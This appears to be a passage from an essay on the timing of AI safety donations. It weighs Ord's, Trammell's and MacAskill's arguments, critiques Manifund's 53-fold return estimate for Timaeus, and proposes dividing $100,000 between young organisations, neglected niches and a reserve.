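Ord wrote an early analysis of the problem in 2014, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. A researcher who works on AI decades before it becomes dangerous may study the wrong part of the problem, or solve something that others would have solved anyway. But correcting a field's direction, training people and recruiting supporters are more useful early because they have longer to take effect, and some research needs an early start because it has to happen in stages that nobody can rush.

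Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work that helped the field grow or improved its direction could be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. In the formula, Q would be above 10 for the specific research and about 0.1 for the work on growth and direction. Commenters replied that a field needs some real research to attract people, and that people learn which questions matter by doing research.

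The argument for delaying research is much weaker now. Ord relied on surveys in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050, so researchers seemed to have 25 to 35 years. Researchers can now study the kinds of models that worry them, and they may have only a few years to do so.

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies donors who support the same cause but differ in patience, meaning how much weight they give to good done later. In the simplest cases, patient donors give nothing at first, and impatient donors give nothing later. The impatient donors will spend early anyway, so the patient ones do better by saving for the years that would otherwise lack money. This favors impatient donors, because they can spend freely and leave the later years to others.

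Trammell's model gives each donor a fixed budget and has no end date. AI safety differs on both points. Most of its potential money will arrive in the next few years, so funding is scarcer now than it will be later, and even a patient donor has reason to give now. The field may also have a deadline. In the two-year example, S falls by about 11% a year while investments grow by 7%, so a dollar invested for later loses about 4% of its value each year even if no new donors arrive.

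A simpler objection to saving for the distant future is that recipients could invest the money themselves. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion in cash to poor people who then invest it at 7% a year. If recipients can earn the same return as the donor, the donor has no investment advantage in holding the money. An AI safety group could likewise save part of a grant and decide when to spend it.

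A more detailed model from 2022 calculates how fast AI safety donors should spend. In the model, a single funder divides money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence make the world better prepared for powerful AI. The chance that powerful AI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so progress helps little at first, a lot in the middle, and little again after that. The model is then used to find the spending plan with the best overall chance of a good outcome, given when powerful AI might arrive.

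It recommended spending between 5% and 35% of the available money each year, when donors were spending at most about 3%. The highest rate applied if AI safety is hard and powerful AI has an even chance of arriving by 2030. The rate fell to about 5% if safety is hard but AI has an even chance of arriving by 2050 instead.

The model assumes that yearly research progress grows with spending to the power 0.3, so the value of the next dollar shrinks with spending to the power 0.7. This makes η 0.7 for research, and the same reasoning gives 0.8 for influence. If funding triples, later openings would have to be 2.4 to 2.6 times better under those values. Both values of η are the modellers' guesses, like most of the model's roughly 40 inputs.

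One of those inputs soon proved badly wrong. More than half of the wealth the model counted was Sam Bankman-Fried's, as estimated in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. The modellers, however, thought the model's biggest weakness was that it largely ignores safety research paid for by other people.

A critic who had studied the same problem objected to treating the field as one funder, because the best plan may change when several funders react to each other's choices, as in game theory. The critic also found that the value of spending after a final warning depended on whether the model's unit of money was one dollar or one million dollars. The modellers replied that their main results assumed no such spending.

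Even if the model is right, its best plan was usually only 5–15% better than spending each year's investment returns and keeping the capital. Charitable programmes differ in effectiveness by far more than that, so most donors would gain more from choosing better grants than from perfecting their schedule.

### Current advice to give quickly

Much recent writing on AI safety donations recommends giving early. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* (2025) urged shareholders in AI companies to sell most of the shares they planned to donate and give the money away. It argued that each year's best projects get funded first, so donors should avoid concentrating their gifts in later years, when more money will be available. It also noted that AI safety advocates spent only about $10 million a year on influencing US policy, while figures in the AI industry had announced more than $100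 million to fight regulation.

These shareholders may expect much more than 7% a year. In the two-year example, waiting would be worthwhile only if their shares rose about 94% a year with η = 1, or about 47% a year with η = 0.5. AI shares have sometimes risen that fast, but when they do, other donors who own them also have more to give, so F rises too.

A commenter on the essay objected that donors will know more in a year, and another illustrated this with made-up numbers. In that example, $1 for a favourite project now is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project next year, but a donor who is free to switch projects would need only $1.40 next year, because they might find something better. In the formula, that freedom gives a Q of about 1.2, which on its own is too small to justify waiting in most of the cases in the table. Others replied that the field learns mainly by doing things,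 so someone has to fund the work it learns from.

The 2026 essay that called for "unhobbled" donors, who can give fast and take risks, also argues that very large funders will at first choose from groups that already exist. A small donor who starts a group now may therefore influence where far larger sums go later. Beyond Coal supports this, since Bloomberg expanded a team that other people had paid for.

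The essay is less convincing on policy windows. In mid-2026 it warned that they were closing before the midterm elections, but the window in Congress reopened afterwards. By then, a donor who had followed the essay's advice completely would have had nothing left to give.

The strongest case for waiting rests on a possible *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. MacAskill argues in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, that large donors should save most of their money for that period. Investments might grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and donors could pay for AI workers instead of competing for scarce staff.

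Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving perhaps 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform that lets individual grantmakers fund projects with other people's money, thinks 30–50% would be better. Manifund benefits when donors give quickly, but its main argument does not depend on that. In its example, a donor has $1 billion, which is half of this year's funding. The donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, but by then other donors' AI shares have also grown, and those donors give $1 trillion a year.

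The donor's money has grown tenfold and the field's funding 500-fold. Leaving out S, the formula gives these results:

- With η = 1, each dollar held does 2% as much good as a dollar given now.
- With η = 0.5, it does 45% as much good.
- With η = 0.3, it does about 55% more good.

Waiting is better if η is below about 0.37. MacAskill's point about AI workers is in effect a reason to expect a low η, because a field that can buy unlimited skilled labour can use far more money well. The trillion dollars is only an illustration, and a smaller rise in funding would favour waiting. But the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, as MacAskill and Davidson also discuss, because someone with $100,000 can give all of it to the best projects available, while someone with billions cannot spend it all well this year.

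### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries to calculate the return on an early grant, using the example of Timaeus, which began as a six-month project to study how AI models develop during training. Grantmakers on Manifund gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023, and it raised about $600,000 that year. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, and divides it by the $600,000 raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the $143,000 given through Manifund would now be "worth" $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has given out through all its regrants.

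The calculation treats later grants as if they were results. A higher price for a company means investors expect more profit, but a grant is money the recipient still has to spend. Resolution could spend all $32 million without making AI any safer, and the figure of 53 would stay the same.

The estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Counting only the other $108 million lowers the return to 36-fold. Counting the full grant but giving Timaeus 5% of the credit instead of 20% lowers it to 13-fold. Timaeus also received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and dividing the $32 million by everything Timaeus is known to have raised gives a return of less than eightfold. Manifund also chose an unusually successful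 example, which it says could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure, so the typical early grant must have done much worse.

A better estimate would be based on what the first grant changed. Suppose it raised the chance of Timaeus's part of Resolution existing by 10 percentage points, and that part does 20% more good than Coefficient Giving's next-best use of the $32 million. The early grant would then have added as much value as $640,000 of Coefficient Giving's ordinary grants, or about 4.5 times its cost. Both inputs are invented, but they are the quantities a real estimate would need. The founder of Timaeus says that Manifund's money let the team start months earlier, which is a real benefit but a much smaller one than creating the whole organisation.

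### The case for a reserve

Even if most money should go out now, a donor may want to keep some for an emergency. Under the assumptions of the two-year example, funding grows by about 73% over one year and S is 0.89. With η = 0.5, a dollar held for that year would ordinarily be worth 0.73 at the end. If there is a 20% chance of an opportunity three times as good as usual, the dollar's expected value rises to 0.73 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3), or 1.02, which is slightly better than giving at once. With η = 1, the expected value is 0.77, which is worse than giving at once.

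Quick donations to AI safety could have been unusually useful at least twice since 2022: when FTX collapsed and left good teams without salaries, and during the political opening that followed the 2026 break-ins. Two such moments in five years make a 20% chance each year look reasonable or even low. However, nobody has shown that grants at those moments did three times as much good as grants at other times.

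The 2022 model allowed for a final warning just before powerful AI arrives. When the warning lasted six months and donors spent a tenth of their money during it, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. But the warning also made faster spending beforehand a better choice, which surprised the modellers. They expected late money to buy very little research, because the useful work might need secret access inside an AI company.

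Donors who keep money for emergencies also need people who are ready to use it. Redwood Research helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and a donor with cash in July 2026 could not have built a similar team from scratch.

A reserve should be in cash or a similarly safe asset. AI shares might fall in the same accident that creates the opening, and a 7% return on $15,000 adds only $1,050 in a year. A donor-advised fund can be the wrong place for a reserve. In the United States, money in such a fund can go only to tax-deductible charities, which can do only limited lobbying. One commenter on the 2025 essay regretted using one after deciding that the best opportunities were elsewhere. A donor who keeps the money outside a fund gives up an immediate tax deduction but can pay for political work when an opening comes.

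### How to divide $100,000

The table shows how a donor with $100,000 might divide it. The amounts are a judgement based on the calculations, and a donor who disagrees about η or Q should change them.

| Use | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Young organisations | $35,000 | $45,000 |
| Neglected niches | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Fast reserve | $15,000 | $25,000 |

**Young organisations** should get their money now in both plans, because larger funders are likely to start supporting this work soon, especially once Anthropic's employees can donate their shares. A gift of $35,000–45,000 would have covered about a quarter to a third of Timaeus's first funding. Under long timelines, new groups should get more money because they have more years to grow. Under short timelines, the donor should choose groups that already have staff and can produce something useful within two years.

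**Neglected niches** are projects that large funders avoid, such as conservative policy groups and lobbying. Coefficient Giving's 2025 estimate for outside donors suggests that their money goes further there. Donors also lose less by waiting, because fewer other donors are coming. If funding for a niche grows by 20% in two years, with η = 1 and S = 0.8, later openings need to be 1.3 times better to justify waiting, compared with 3.3 times when funding triples. Someone with long timelines could therefore give $15,000 now and the other $15,000 a year later, after seeing how the first grants went. Someone with short timelines should give the full $50,000 within the year.

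**The fast reserve** is smaller under short timelines because each year of waiting is riskier. The donor should agree in advance with one or two groups, or with a regranting organisation, on what would count as an emergency, and give the money away after 12 months if none occurs. The loss from being wrong is modest. With η = 1 and the 20% chance of a better opening, holding $15,000 for a year loses the equivalent of about $3,400 in donations made today.

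A donor can also combine the two plans. Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates, because even Kokotajlo's forecast runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. A donor halfway between the plans would give $40,000 to young organisations and $40,000 to neglected niches, and keep $20,000 in reserve.
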